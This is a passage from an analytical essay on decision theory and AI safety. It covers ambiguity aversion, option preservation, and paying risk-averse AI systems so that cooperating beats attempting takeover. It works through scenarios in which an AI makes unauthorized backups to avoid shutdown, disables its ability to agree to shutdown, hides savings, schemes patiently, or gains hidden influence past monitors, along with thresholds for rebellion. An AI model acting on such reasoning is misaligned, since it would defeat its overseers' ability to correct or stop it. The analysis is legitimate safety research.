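The agent would like to bet and guess blue, because 60 balls are blue or green whatever the mix. If it then learns that the ball isn't green, it updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes's rule. The chance that the ball is amber is now at least 1/3, while the chance that it is blue could be zero, so the agent prefers to guess amber. Blue was attractive because it formed a hedge together with green, which is now ruled out.

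Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, since the agent's later preferences contradict its earlier plan. An agent that foresees the change knows it would guess amber after betting, which makes the bet worth only 1/3, so it takes the safe action for 1/2. If it could remove the amber guess beforehand, the bet would be worth 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/6 to do so. An expected-utility maximizer that updates by Bayes's rule would give up nothing, however risk-averse it was, because learning that the ball wasn't green would not change its ranking of amber and blue.

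Dekel and colleagues allow for agents that prefer commitment in some contingencies, a preference that Kreps's condition rules out. A conflict between an agent's current and later preferences can make it want to commit, and can also make it turn down free information. Siniscalchi mentions binding contracts and delegation to a machine as ways to commit.

An agent could also avoid the conflict by changing how it decides. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) states that an agent that isn't neutral towards ambiguity has to relax either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes still possible should matter to a decision. An agent that gives up consequentialism can stick to blue. Alternatively, an agent can work backwards and assume the worst at each step, an approach Siniscalchi attributes to Epstein and Schneider. It then values "bet, then guess blue"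 at 0 from the beginning, because it combines the worst case for green with the worst case for blue. It doesn't want to remove amber, and it takes the safe action. But in this example it no longer shows the preferences Ellsberg described. Miao and Wang's investors work backwards in this way, so extra options can't hurt them.

The exception therefore applies only to some ambiguity-averse agents, and it doesn't necessarily make them safer, because such an agent removes whichever option threatens its present plan. If it plans to keep running but expects that it would agree to shut down when its overseers ask, it could have a reason to disable its ability to agree.

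### Whose options stay open

An agent that keeps its own options open can take options away from others. Suppose an AI scheduling agent can reserve, for free, the only meeting room available tomorrow. There is a 10% chance that it will need the room, which would then be worth 10 to it, so the reservation is worth 1 on average. A colleague has a 90% chance of needing the room at the same time, also for a benefit of 10. If the agent reserves the room and doesn't release it, the colleague loses 9 on average. Even a risk-neutral agent with no ill will reserves the room unless it gives the colleague's benefit at least a ninth of the weight it gives its own.

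Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied a similar conflict between two people. In small simulated grids, they trained an assistant to increase a user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. This measure differs from the average optimal value used in the power-seeking theorems. The assistant could move boxes, which sometimes blocked a bystander's path. The bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

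The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm, so the conflict is common in these grids but not inevitable. The simulated bystanders followed fixed policies, whereas real people might adapt or object. The assistant was also expanding a user's options rather than its own, so the experiment demonstrates the conflict but does not measure how often a self-protective agent would cause it.

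A penalty for irreversible effects might miss some of this harm. Yang and colleagues note that a situation can remain reachable while the bystander loses influence over whether it occurs. For example, someone may still be able to use a meeting room, but only when another person's assistant releases it.

In the three-option case, the backup creates the same conflict over the off switch. It protects the agent's option to continue by taking away most of the overseers' ability to stop the agent. An agent designed to preserve options would therefore need to count the overseers' options as well as its own.

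## Why risk-averse agents decline gambles on takeover

Unlike a backup, which protects what an agent already has, a failed takeover attempt could leave the agent with nothing. Since about 2010, several researchers have argued that an AI system with diminishing returns to resources would not attempt a takeover that might fail, provided people offered it something worth keeping.

### Diminishing returns and cooperation

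Omohundro's drives are most alarming in a system strong enough to take whatever it wants. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) considered systems that could plausibly defeat people but couldn't be confident of it. The less likely such a system is to win, the less reason it has to start a conflict instead of cooperating. Shulman suggested that if developers can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also commit to rewards that make cooperating closer in value to winning for the system.

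At a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, Anna Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, presented joint work with Shulman. Her example is a confined AI that gives an escape attempt an 80% chance of winning it the universe and a 20% chance of ending in shutdown. If it cooperates, it receives a reward. It tries to escape only if

0.8 × u(universe) + 0.2 × u(shutdown) > u(reward)

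Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has an 80% chance of gaining it the universe and a 20% chance of getting it shut down. If shutdown has utility 0 and the universe has utility 1, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.8, so the AI cooperates if the reward for cooperating is worth more than 0.8 to it. A risk-neutral AI would want over 80% of the universe, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would settle for a small share.

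Salamon pointed out that people are often this cautious. She cited a question from the jurist Richard Posner about whether people would prefer a guaranteed happy life or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most people apparently choose the happy life.

To argue that AI systems might be cautious too, Salamon imagined one that values copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of n copies. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, so the AI prefers a sure trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. If n is vastly larger, the AI may focus on the possibility that unknown physics would give it access to far more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and Salamon argued that the ability to run experiments doesn't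 grow in proportion to an AI's share of the universe.

In his conference abstract for *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claimed that risk aversion about resources is "a convergent result of diverse utility functions", with only a narrow class of exceptions. The genome example supports this only in part. An AI that wants as many copies of a genome as possible, and gives no weight to exotic physics, is risk-neutral about resources, and such goals are easy to describe. An AI that wants to run experiments might not be satisfied with a trillionth of the universe, even if experiments have diminishing returns.

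Where risk aversion holds, both sides can gain from a deal, because people would also rather have half the universe for certain than flip a coin for all of it. Salamon listed two limits on such deals. First, people might break their promises, or their society might become too unstable to keep them, so small promises that they can fulfil quickly are more trustworthy. Second, the deal works only while the AI is in a middle range of power, because a much weaker AI is no threat and a much stronger one has a better chance of escaping than of receiving its reward. The Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing convergent instrumental goals* presents a formal model from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a similar implication, that rational agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than force would.

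Salamon also suggested building an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take longer than a second. But such an AI might tamper with the clock it uses to measure time. If its designers gave it a more robust notion of time, it might work on a time machine to keep returning to the moment it cares about.

### The price of cooperation

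Forethought, a research organisation, published *Risk-Averse AIs* in June 2026. Its authors, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, do not count on AI systems being risk-averse by default. They propose training systems towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α is a positive number that sets how risk-averse the agent is. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. For this function, the ratio is α at every level of wealth. If α is 0.01, the first $100 gives the agent 63% of the utility it could ever have.

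Suppose the agent thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability p_win, bringing it wealth W, and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it x with probability p_pay and otherwise nothing. Since u(0) = 0, the two expected utilities are

EU(rebel) = p_win × (1 − e^(−αW))

EU(cooperate) = p_pay × (1 − e^(−αx))

When W is huge, e^(−αW) is practically zero, so rebellion is worth p_win. Cooperation is better if

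p_pay × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p_win

If p_pay is greater than p_win, solving for x gives

x > (1/α) ln(p_pay / (p_pay − p_win))

*Risk-Averse AIs* gives an example of an agent with a risk-aversion parameter, α, of 0.01. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and that there is only a 51% chance people will keep their promise to pay it. To prefer the promise to attempting takeover, it must be offered more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18 (rounded up to $394 in the paper). A much less risk-averse agent, with α = 0.000001, needs 10,000 times as much, or about $3.94 million. That agent is close to risk-neutral about ordinary sums, being roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001.

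The formula also gives the payment at other levels of trust, still with a 50% chance of takeover. The last column gives the share of the prize that a risk-neutral agent would want.

| Chance of being paid | Payment, α = 0.01 | Payment, α = 0.000001 | Risk-neutral agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | $622 | $6.22 million | 99.8% of the prize |
| 51% | $393 | $3.93 million | 98% |
| 60% | $179 | $1.79 million | 83% |
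| 75% | $110 | $1.10 million | 67% |
| 90% | $81 | $0.81 million | 56% |

If payment is 50% likely or less, no amount is enough for either CARA agent. Just above 50%, a few hundred dollars is enough for the more risk-averse one. The agent's confidence that it will be paid therefore matters far more than the size of the payment. An agent with α = 0.01 in the position of Salamon's AI would accept about $161 instead of an 80% chance of the universe if it were certain of the money, but it would refuse any sum if it thought payment was only 80% likely.

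These payments are present values, so the running cost is low. If the agent discounts the future at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million equals about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, because developers may misjudge an AI's risk aversion or its trust in them, and AI systems may have interests that matter morally. They would also pay each running copy of a model separately, since a copy may not care about money paid to the others.

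### Why the utility limit and constant caution matter

Diminishing returns alone don't make an agent willing to cooperate for a small payment. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth is risk-averse, but its utility is unbounded. If a takeover attempt had a 50% chance of success and a promised payment had a 51% chance of being made, the agent would want about 96% of the prize to cooperate, only slightly less than a risk-neutral agent would. For any payment people offered, a large enough prize would make it prefer rebellion. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), by contrast, would get a utility of at most 1 from the whole universe, and would already get 0.98 from $394.

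The same limit affects how a CARA agent responds to bribes. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay what it promises, the outsider can't win it over no matter how much it offers. This protects the developers only while the agent trusts them more than the outsider. If it trusted a hostile government more, that government could hire it just as cheaply.

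Under CARA, the agent's existing wealth also doesn't affect its choices. If the agent owns w₀ and keeps it whatever happens, each outcome's shortfall from the utility ceiling is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−αw₀), so the ranking of its options stays the same. Paying such an agent for years wouldn't make it bolder, whereas agents with log utility take larger risks as they grow richer. Developers can also judge whether a choice fits the intended level of caution without knowing how rich the agent thinks it is.

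People might instead confiscate a rebel's savings, which would strengthen the deterrent. An agent with $400 in savings already has 98% of the utility it could ever get, so it would risk losing those savings in a failed rebellion only if its chance of success were above 98%. But the threat of confiscation gives the agent a reason to hide its savings, because if people can't seize them, a failed rebellion would cost it only its future payments.

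A capable AI might reason its way out of such extreme caution. Under many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses one favourable bet would accept a long series of them, so it might start acting as if it were risk-neutral once it realized it would face such bets repeatedly. Copies of an AI might reach the same conclusion about bets they face collectively. Thornley and MacAskill point out that this doesn't happen under CARA. For example, suppose a coin toss pays $200 for heads and loses $100 for tails. An agent with α = 0.01 that can go into debt treats one toss as equivalent to a sure loss of about $36, and a hundred independent tosses as equivalent to a sure loss of about $3,550. It refuses the series, even though the series has an average gain of $5,000 and a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

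Most people would call that refusal foolish, and Thornley and MacAskill agree that CARA preferences seem unwise. They argue that an agent with these preferences still has no reason, by its own standards, to give them up. Such an agent maximizes expected utility, so it isn't vulnerable to the sure losses in Omohundro's argument.

### The three-option case under CARA

Now let α be 0.01 per unit of resources in the three-option case. Having 100 units is worth 0.632, 95 units 0.613, a single unit 0.010, and 1,000 units almost exactly 1. The expected utilities are

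Comply: 0.9 × 0.632 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.570

Insure: 0.99 × 0.613 + 0.01 × 0.010 = 0.607

Seize: 0.5 × 1.000 + 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.505

Seize, the risk-neutral agent's first choice, is now the worst option, but the risk-averse agent still makes the unauthorized backup instead of complying. Seize would become the best option again if its chance of success rose above about 60%, or if α fell below about 0.0075.

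Increasing α doesn't make the agent choose Comply, because Insure beats it at every positive value. The same risk aversion that makes the agent refuse the gamble also makes the backup more attractive. If Seize is unavailable, a risk-neutral agent would give up at most 9 units for the backup, while this agent would give up about 14.

The overseers could compensate an agent that complies with shutdown. Suppose a compliant agent ends up with 49 units after a shutdown, including the one it would have kept anyway, while an agent that made a backup still ends up with 1. Comply is then worth 0.608, slightly more than Insure. If the overseers compensated the agent even when it had made a backup, it would need just over 55 units to prefer Comply, because making a backup would no longer forfeit the money. The agent also has to be able to use its compensation after shutdown, perhaps through a fund that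 spends the money on its goals.

The risk of detection can have the same effect, so the backup is most tempting when it is hard to find. If the overseers shut the agent down whenever they found a backup, a detection chance of a little over 6% would be enough to make it comply without compensation. *Risk-Averse AIs* combines payment with a similar threat, since an AI keeps its wage only if it follows instructions and isn't caught doing anything suspicious.

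Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related problem with an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, it cooperates, because cooperation has an expected utility of about 0.50 and theft only about 0.09. If α is above roughly 0.07, it steals, because $10 then gives it more than half of its maximum possible utility, so the higher probability matters more to it than the larger sum.

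Insure similarly appeals to the agent because it offers a slightly smaller amount with a higher probability. But theft becomes attractive only if α is too high, so developers could avoid this by choosing a lower value. In the three-option case, no choice of α removes the temptation to make a backup, so the overseers have to change what the agent gains by making one.

### Training and trust

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers pay AI systems with real resources such as money or computing time. Points would be cheaper, but an AI might be risk-averse about points and risk-neutral about something else it cares about, such as paperclips. This is harder with real resources. If a dollar always buys the same number of paperclips, an AI that is risk-averse about dollars but risk-neutral about paperclips must be irrational or misinformed. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training an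 AI to be risk-averse about money would therefore also change what it ultimately values, because irrational choices or false beliefs would hurt its performance elsewhere.

They propose offering the AI real choices between lotteries during training, such as a sure $4 or a 50% chance of $10, and rewarding the choice that fits the intended utility function. They also propose adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, with each payment sized so that the AI's utility from money rises in proportion to its reward. For example, if α is 0.01, the AI starts with nothing, and each success should add 0.1 to its utility, then the first success earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the third $13.35. The payments grow because each additional dollar adds less utility. Developers have to limit the total reward, since a tenth success would require an infinite payment. An AI that learns to maximize expected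 reward under this scheme also behaves as if it maximized expected CARA utility.

An AI that already had ambitious goals could make cautious choices in training to avoid being modified, as Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge. They hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such deception. Developers also can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over, so caution learned with small sums would have to carry over to far larger stakes.

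The AI also has to believe the offer of payment. Developers control most of what it sees, and they and their users may make false offers, which would weaken its trust in real ones. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AI systems regularly, setting aside a communication channel in which nobody makes false offers, and perhaps creating a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AI systems. Offers of small payments are also easier to believe, because the AI knows that people can easily afford them.

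Developers could also give an AI whatever it happens to want, if that takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that this would reduce what an AI could gain by disempowering its developers and make it more willing to reveal motives they didn't intend it to have. Withholding these rewards whenever developers noticed dangerous behaviour would also encourage the AI to behave safely.

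### Missed warnings, patient schemers and work that is hard to check

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover when its chances are poor, fail, and so alert people to the danger. A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether risk-averse AIs would give no such "warning shots" and rebel only once nobody could stop them. One reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would similarly warn people without the damage of an attempted takeover.

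Paid evidence would probably be less convincing than a failed takeover, since sceptics could say the developers had bought a confession. Outsiders might find paid evidence more persuasive if they could test the AI themselves, for instance by giving it money, telling it to donate to a particular charity, and promising not to punish it for spending the money on something else. But relying on failed takeovers for evidence is dangerous, because if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%.

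A schemer, an AI that hides its real goals until it can act on them, might also collect its wages and wait for better odds. If the CARA agent in the three-option case could wait to learn whether Seize would succeed, it would do as the risk-neutral agent did earlier and make a backup first, then take over only if it would win. Payments wouldn't restrain it once it knew it would win, but Thornley and MacAskill hope that people can buy enough safety research from less powerful systems to align the stronger ones that follow.

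A very cautious schemer might also refuse deals as well as rebellions, and a large wage could make this more likely. An AI that is sure of keeping a wage with a present value of $394 by staying silent already has 98% of its maximum possible utility. If it might lose everything by confessing, it will stay silent unless it is more than 98% sure that the developers will honour the deal, however much they offer. Developers who want a confession would therefore have to guarantee the existing wage, whatever the AI reveals.

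Paying an AI also works less well when people can't tell good work from bad. For tasks they can check, a risk-averse AI's price is low. Suppose proving a conjecture useful for safety research would lower an AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. But an AI paid whenever people approve its alignment plan has a reason to make the plan look convincing, whether or not it would work.

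To reduce this problem, Thornley and MacAskill suggest examining parts of the work closely, having another AI criticize it, and deferring some of the payment until people can judge the results. Deferral raises the price only modestly. An AI that would accept $394 today would need about $633 after five years at a 10% discount rate. It could receive an ordinary wage in the meantime, so its income wouldn't depend on whether people liked its advice.

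An AI might still doubt that honest advice would prevent a disaster that also threatened its own goals. In one of Thornley's examples, honest advice has a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and rebellion has a 50% chance. He calculates that the AI would give honest advice if it had at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" some gains, that is, using its pay to achieve part of its goal despite the catastrophe. He thinks almost all goals allow this. For example, an AI that wants to create paperclips can start making them as soon as it has money.

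Deferred payment works only if people survive to assess the AI's advice and can eventually recognize its flaws. If a flaw in an alignment plan becomes visible only when a later system takes over, the AI will already have collected its wages and nobody will be able to withhold its bonus.

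## When taking control is the low-risk choice

In the takeover attempts described so far, rebelling was riskier for the agent than cooperating, but the opposite can also be true. An agent that relies on people for its pay and continued operation runs the risk that they will make mistakes, break their promises or lose power themselves. If the agent is strong enough to take control with little danger, doing so removes that risk.

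A change to the three-option case shows how risk aversion can then cause a takeover. Suppose the agent can now overpower its overseers with only a 0.1% chance of failure and shutdown. Taking control would use up 12 of its 100 units and bring it no new resources. Its only alternative is Comply, which has a 10% chance of shutdown. A risk-neutral agent complies, since it expects 90.1 units from Comply and only 87.9 from taking control. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 instead takes control, which gives it an expected utility of 0.585, compared with 0.570 for Comply.

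### Near-certain success

How confident an AI must be before it rebels depends on what it would lose. In Thornley's example, an agent with α = 0.01 has a salary with a present value of $800, which gives it a utility of about 0.9997, just below the ceiling of 1. If the salary is certain and a failed takeover would leave the agent with nothing, it rebels only when it thinks its chance of success is above about 99.97%.

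Few systems would be that confident. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an AI might suspect that an apparent opportunity was a test, that monitors were watching it, or that its training run would fail.

The 99.97% threshold assumes complete trust, however. An agent that is less sure of its salary rebels at lower odds:

| Agent's confidence in payment | Rebels above, salary worth $394 | Rebels above, salary worth $800 | Rebels above, unlimited salary |
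|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.06% | 99.97% | Never |
| 99% | 97.07% | 98.97% | 99% |
| 90% | 88.25% | 89.97% | 90% |
| 60% | 58.83% | 59.98% | 60% |

Beyond a few hundred dollars, more money barely raises the threshold, while each percentage point of lost trust lowers it by about a point. An overwhelmingly strong AI might estimate its chance of success at 99.999%, and people would have to be more reliable than that to deter it. Risk aversion stops giving protection here, but it doesn't create the danger, since a risk-neutral agent with the same salary would rebel at almost any odds.

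One critic of the proposal put the chance of cooperation at no more than 90%, because some person or organisation might seize power first. A defender replied that a company could pay such small sums without anyone else's help, and could automate them to make payment at least 99.9% reliable. The defender would eventually give the AI control of the payment account. This would make the AI more confident of being paid, but the AI could then rebel without risking its pay.

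Another objection is that the danger from people accumulates. Each year brings a new chance of human error, institutional decay or political change, whereas an escape attempt is a single risk. Thornley replies that a CARA agent is effectively short-sighted, because at any moment it cares about little beyond its next $400. At $10 a day, it will probably earn that amount well before anything goes wrong. If there is a 10% chance each year that payments stop permanently, an agent earning $10 a day would rebel only with a chance of success above about 99.7%. At 10 cents a day, roughly the minimum wage in the earlier example, the threshold falls to about 75%, because the agent must wait years for its $400.

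Thornley's reply works best if the agent can quickly spend its pay on something it values that nobody can undo. If human error could also wipe out its savings, each year of cooperation would put them all at risk, and taking control would look safer.

All these thresholds assume an agent that follows the CARA formula exactly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports on training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to be cautious about small stakes. When the stakes were astronomically high, the trained model chose to cooperate about 46% to 67% of the time, depending on the training method, up from 2.45% before training. That is a large change, but it still falls far short of dependably refusing to rebel at any odds below 99.97%.

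### Takeover to prevent a catastrophe

An agent might also take control because it fears something worse than losing its pay. CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so an agent that can suffer losses as well as gains cares a great deal about avoiding large losses. Thornley and MacAskill examine this in an appendix, using the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its score p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), and each dollar lets it create one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

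As before, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and cooperation has a 51% chance of bringing the AI $394. There is now also an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful takeover prevents the catastrophe completely. Payment doesn't prevent it, but lets the AI offset it with 394 blue paperclips. These are the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | If the AI rebels | If the AI cooperates |
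|---|---|---|
| Successful takeover, no catastrophe | 50% | – |
| Payment, no catastrophe | – | 40.8% |
| No payment, no catastrophe | 40% | 39.2% |
| Catastrophe, softened by payment | – | 10.2% |
| Unmitigated catastrophe | 10% | 9.8% |

The AI cooperates even though cooperation doubles the total chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 20%. An unmitigated catastrophe has a utility of about −485 million, and a softened one about −9.4 million. The payment offsets less than a fifth of the red paperclips but removes 98% of the loss in utility. For this AI, a 10.2% chance of a softened catastrophe is therefore about as bad as a 0.198% chance of an unmitigated one. Cooperation also carries a 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe, so its total risk is equivalent to a 9.998% chance of one, just below the 10% chance if the AI rebels. The benefits of a successful takeover hardly affect the choice,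 since they add at most 1 to utility.

The argument depends on the AI being able to use its payment when there is a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill think it plausibly could, by soon spending the money on achieving its goals to a small extent. Let q be the share of catastrophes in which an AI that has been paid can do this. The chance of an unmitigated catastrophe under cooperation is then 20% × (1 − 0.51q), which is below 10% only if q is above about 98%. If q were 95%, the chance would be 10.3%, and the AI would rebel however much people offered. If the AI were 90% confident of payment, q would need to be only about 56%. In general, cooperation is the lower-risk choice only if the chance of payment multiplied by q is greater than the chance of a successful takeover.

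The 20% has no effect on this condition, because it multiplies the risk under both options. This is relevant to another objection to the proposal, that an AI might seize power because rival AIs elsewhere are about to do so. A greater danger from rivals wouldn't by itself make this AI rebel. Its choice depends on whether its wages would still do it any good after a rival had won. If the rival would confiscate or destroy everything the AI had bought, q would be close to zero and taking control first could be the cautious choice.

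The same problem arises if only the winner of an all-out war decides how many red paperclips there will be. Thornley accepts that the AI would then care only about winning, but he considers this situation unlikely. He adds that even a fairly small chance that money could make the catastrophe less severe would make the AI risk-averse about resources again. That small chance would not always be enough to make the AI cooperate, though, because q must still be large when a takeover is likely to succeed.

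Thornley and MacAskill concede that a fear of catastrophe could also make the AI disobedient. They imagine an AI that cares only about human welfare and is told to do something that would almost certainly benefit people greatly, but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. The AI might refuse, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate.

Paying the AI makes it more willing to obey, but how much more also depends on how well it can use the money. Suppose obeying multiplies the risk of catastrophe by k, but gives the AI a probability m of being paid and using the money to soften any catastrophe that occurs. The AI obeys if k(1 − m) is less than 1. It will tolerate a doubling of the risk if m is above 50%, and a tenfold increase if m is above 90%. It would obey an instruction that raised the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand only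 if m were above 99.9%.

Thornley and MacAskill advise developers not to combine CARA preferences with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints. They prefer AI systems that follow instructions within limits, because for such a system, causing a catastrophe would be serious disobedience, which it could avoid by obeying. This is sensible advice for the goals developers choose, but risk aversion is supposed to be a safeguard for when an AI ends up with other goals, and developers can't be sure those goals won't produce the dangerous combination.

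Other people could also exploit the AI's fear. An adversary might threaten to create a million red paperclips and then destroy the Earth unless the AI secretly helps the adversary take over. The threat doesn't have to be very credible, because if the adversary would carry it out with probability 2% after a refusal and 1% after obedience, obeying halves the risk. Thornley replies that developers can observe the AI more closely than an adversary can, and could promise it extra pay for reporting threats. Again, extra pay helps only if the AI could use it to reduce the threatened harm, which it could hardly do once the Earth was destroyed.

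### Takeover to reduce long-run variance

An agent may dislike how unpredictable the future is when people are in charge, even if it fears no particular catastrophe. Suppose an AI spends its wages on making paperclips. Its activity slightly changes where people are and when, and eventually which children they conceive. Those children grow up to found different companies and buy different products, which could greatly change the number of paperclips. Working for modest wages therefore seems safe but is a gamble over how many paperclips will exist. An AI that controlled the world could keep human decisions from having much effect on the total.

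In a further appendix to *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill work out how much this matters. They assume that a successful takeover brings a fixed 1,000 paperclips. The other outcomes (a failed takeover, and cooperation with or without payment) each have a random number Y added to them, drawn independently from the same distribution. Under CARA, adding Y multiplies an outcome's expected shortfall from the utility ceiling by M, the average of e^(−0.01Y). If x is the number of paperclips the payment can buy, the total expected shortfalls are

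Rebel: 0.5M + 0.5e^(−10)

Cooperate: 0.49M + 0.51M × e^(−0.01x)

The AI prefers the smaller shortfall. With no randomness, M is 1 and the AI cooperates if x is above 392.95. M can grow without limit as the spread of Y increases, but the AI will always cooperate if x is above 393.18, because the randomness also affects failed takeovers. These make up half the cases under rebellion, while cooperation leaves the AI without the x paperclips in only 49% of cases. People therefore have to offer at most 0.23 extra paperclips. If a successful takeover would bring far more than 1,000 paperclips, the increase is even smaller, because winning already brings the AI so close to its ceiling that certainty adds almost nothing.

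The result depends on a failed takeover being as unpredictable as cooperation. A failed takeover might be more unpredictable, for instance if it started a war, which would strengthen the case for cooperating. But cooperation might be more unpredictable if it helped people build technologies that made the future harder to foresee, while a failed takeover frightened them into halting AI development. If M were just over 2% larger under cooperation than after a failed takeover, no payment would be enough to make the AI cooperate in this example. For normally distributed randomness, an additional standard deviation of about 20 paperclips would make M that much larger. Trust protects people here too, because an AI that was 90% confident of payment could tolerate an additional standard deviation of about 180.

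Some critics think a strong AI would see people as an unpredictable threat to its long-term goals, and would take over decisively to remove that threat. The appendices don't answer this objection for an AI that is more likely to succeed at a takeover than to receive its pay, because their results apply only when pay is the more likely outcome. Some of the AI systems discussed later, under predictability, have a more direct motive for control because they try to minimize surprise itself.

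### Gradual and hidden influence

So far, we have modelled a takeover as a single attempt that either succeeds or ruins the agent. Critics point out that an AI might gain control with much less risk. It could slowly steer a culture's values towards its own, or exert influence through many channels at once, such as slightly more compelling social media feeds, with each effect too small to notice. It could keep collecting its wages while doing so.

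Defenders of the proposal doubt that such subtle methods would work well before AI systems become superintelligent. Each action achieves less, so the AI must act more often, which gives monitors more chances to catch it. One defender also expects AI persuasion to remain too weak to matter until late in AI development. On this view, slow methods have too little time to work if progress is fast, and if progress is slow, people may have learned to align AI systems before those systems become capable of such methods. These are forecasts about capabilities and timing, so we can't evaluate them by examining the agent's decision rule.

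Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether AI systems might save their wages and gradually buy control of civilization. They think a very risk-averse AI would hardly ever make risky investments, so its wealth would grow slowly. They compare the wages to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals, who already command troops. The wine barely improves the generals' ability to stage a coup but may greatly reduce their desire for one. This answer is limited because Thornley and MacAskill expect AI systems, like the generals, to hold powerful positions. An AI that runs a company, advises world leaders or governs an institution could gain influence through its work without investing anything.

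Suppose the agent with the $800 salary could use hidden influence to make its payment certain, but would lose everything if monitors discovered the influence. If it were already certain of payment, it would have nothing to gain, and even if the influence would eventually give it the whole universe, it would accept at most about a 0.03% risk of discovery. If it were only 90% confident of payment, it would accept a risk of up to 10% just to secure the salary people had already promised it.

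## Log-optimal betting and who ends up with the most resources

Unlike Thornley and MacAskill's very risk-averse AI, an agent with log utility readily takes favourable risks, though it also avoids ruin. Over a long enough series of bets, it will almost certainly end up richer than an agent that always picks the bet with the highest average payoff. If resources bring power, the log-utility agent could also end up with more power, even though it wants resources less.

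### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire before they are public. The wire is noisy, so each result he hears is correct only with probability p. He can bet any amount at even money. Betting everything every time would maximize his average fortune, but the first wrong message would leave him with nothing.

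Suppose instead that he always stakes the same fraction s of his current fortune. Each win multiplies the fortune by 1 + s and each loss multiplies it by 1 − s. Starting from V₀, after m wins and n losses he has

V = V₀ × (1 + s)^m × (1 − s)^n

Over a long series, the share of bets he wins settles at p. The average growth in the logarithm of his fortune per bet therefore approaches

G = p ln(1 + s) + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

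G is largest when p/(1 + s) = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which gives s = 2p − 1. If he wins 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his fortune on each bet. Maximizing G is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth at every bet, so an agent with log utility follows this rule.

The next table shows what different stakes do over 100 bets with a 60% chance of winning. Results are multiples of the starting fortune.

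| Stake | Median result | Average result | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 4.5 | 7.2 | 6% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 7.5 | 51 | 18% |
| 40% (double Kelly) | 0.78 | 2,200 | 54% |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million | Almost 100% |

A gambler who bets everything each time has about 1 chance in 15 billion trillion of having any money left after 100 bets, and the average of 83 million comes entirely from that case. Halving the Kelly stake reduces the growth rate by only a quarter and makes losses much rarer. Doubling it eliminates growth, even though every bet is still favourable.

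In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that a gambler's fortune grows without limit if the fraction bet each time is below a critical value, and shrinks towards zero if it is above. For the 60% bet, the critical value is about 39%. Breiman proved that a gambler whose strategy stays different from the Kelly rule eventually falls infinitely far behind one who follows it. He also proved that no other strategy reaches a sufficiently distant target in less time on average.

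If a bet wins with probability p and pays b times the stake, the best fraction of wealth to bet is p − (1 − p)/b. This fraction is very small for long shots, even very favourable ones. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, mentions a way of buying lottery tickets with unpopular numbers that has an average profit of about 83%. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor would buy only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth, because most of that profit comes from prizes that the bettor will almost certainly never win.

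### Samuelson's objection

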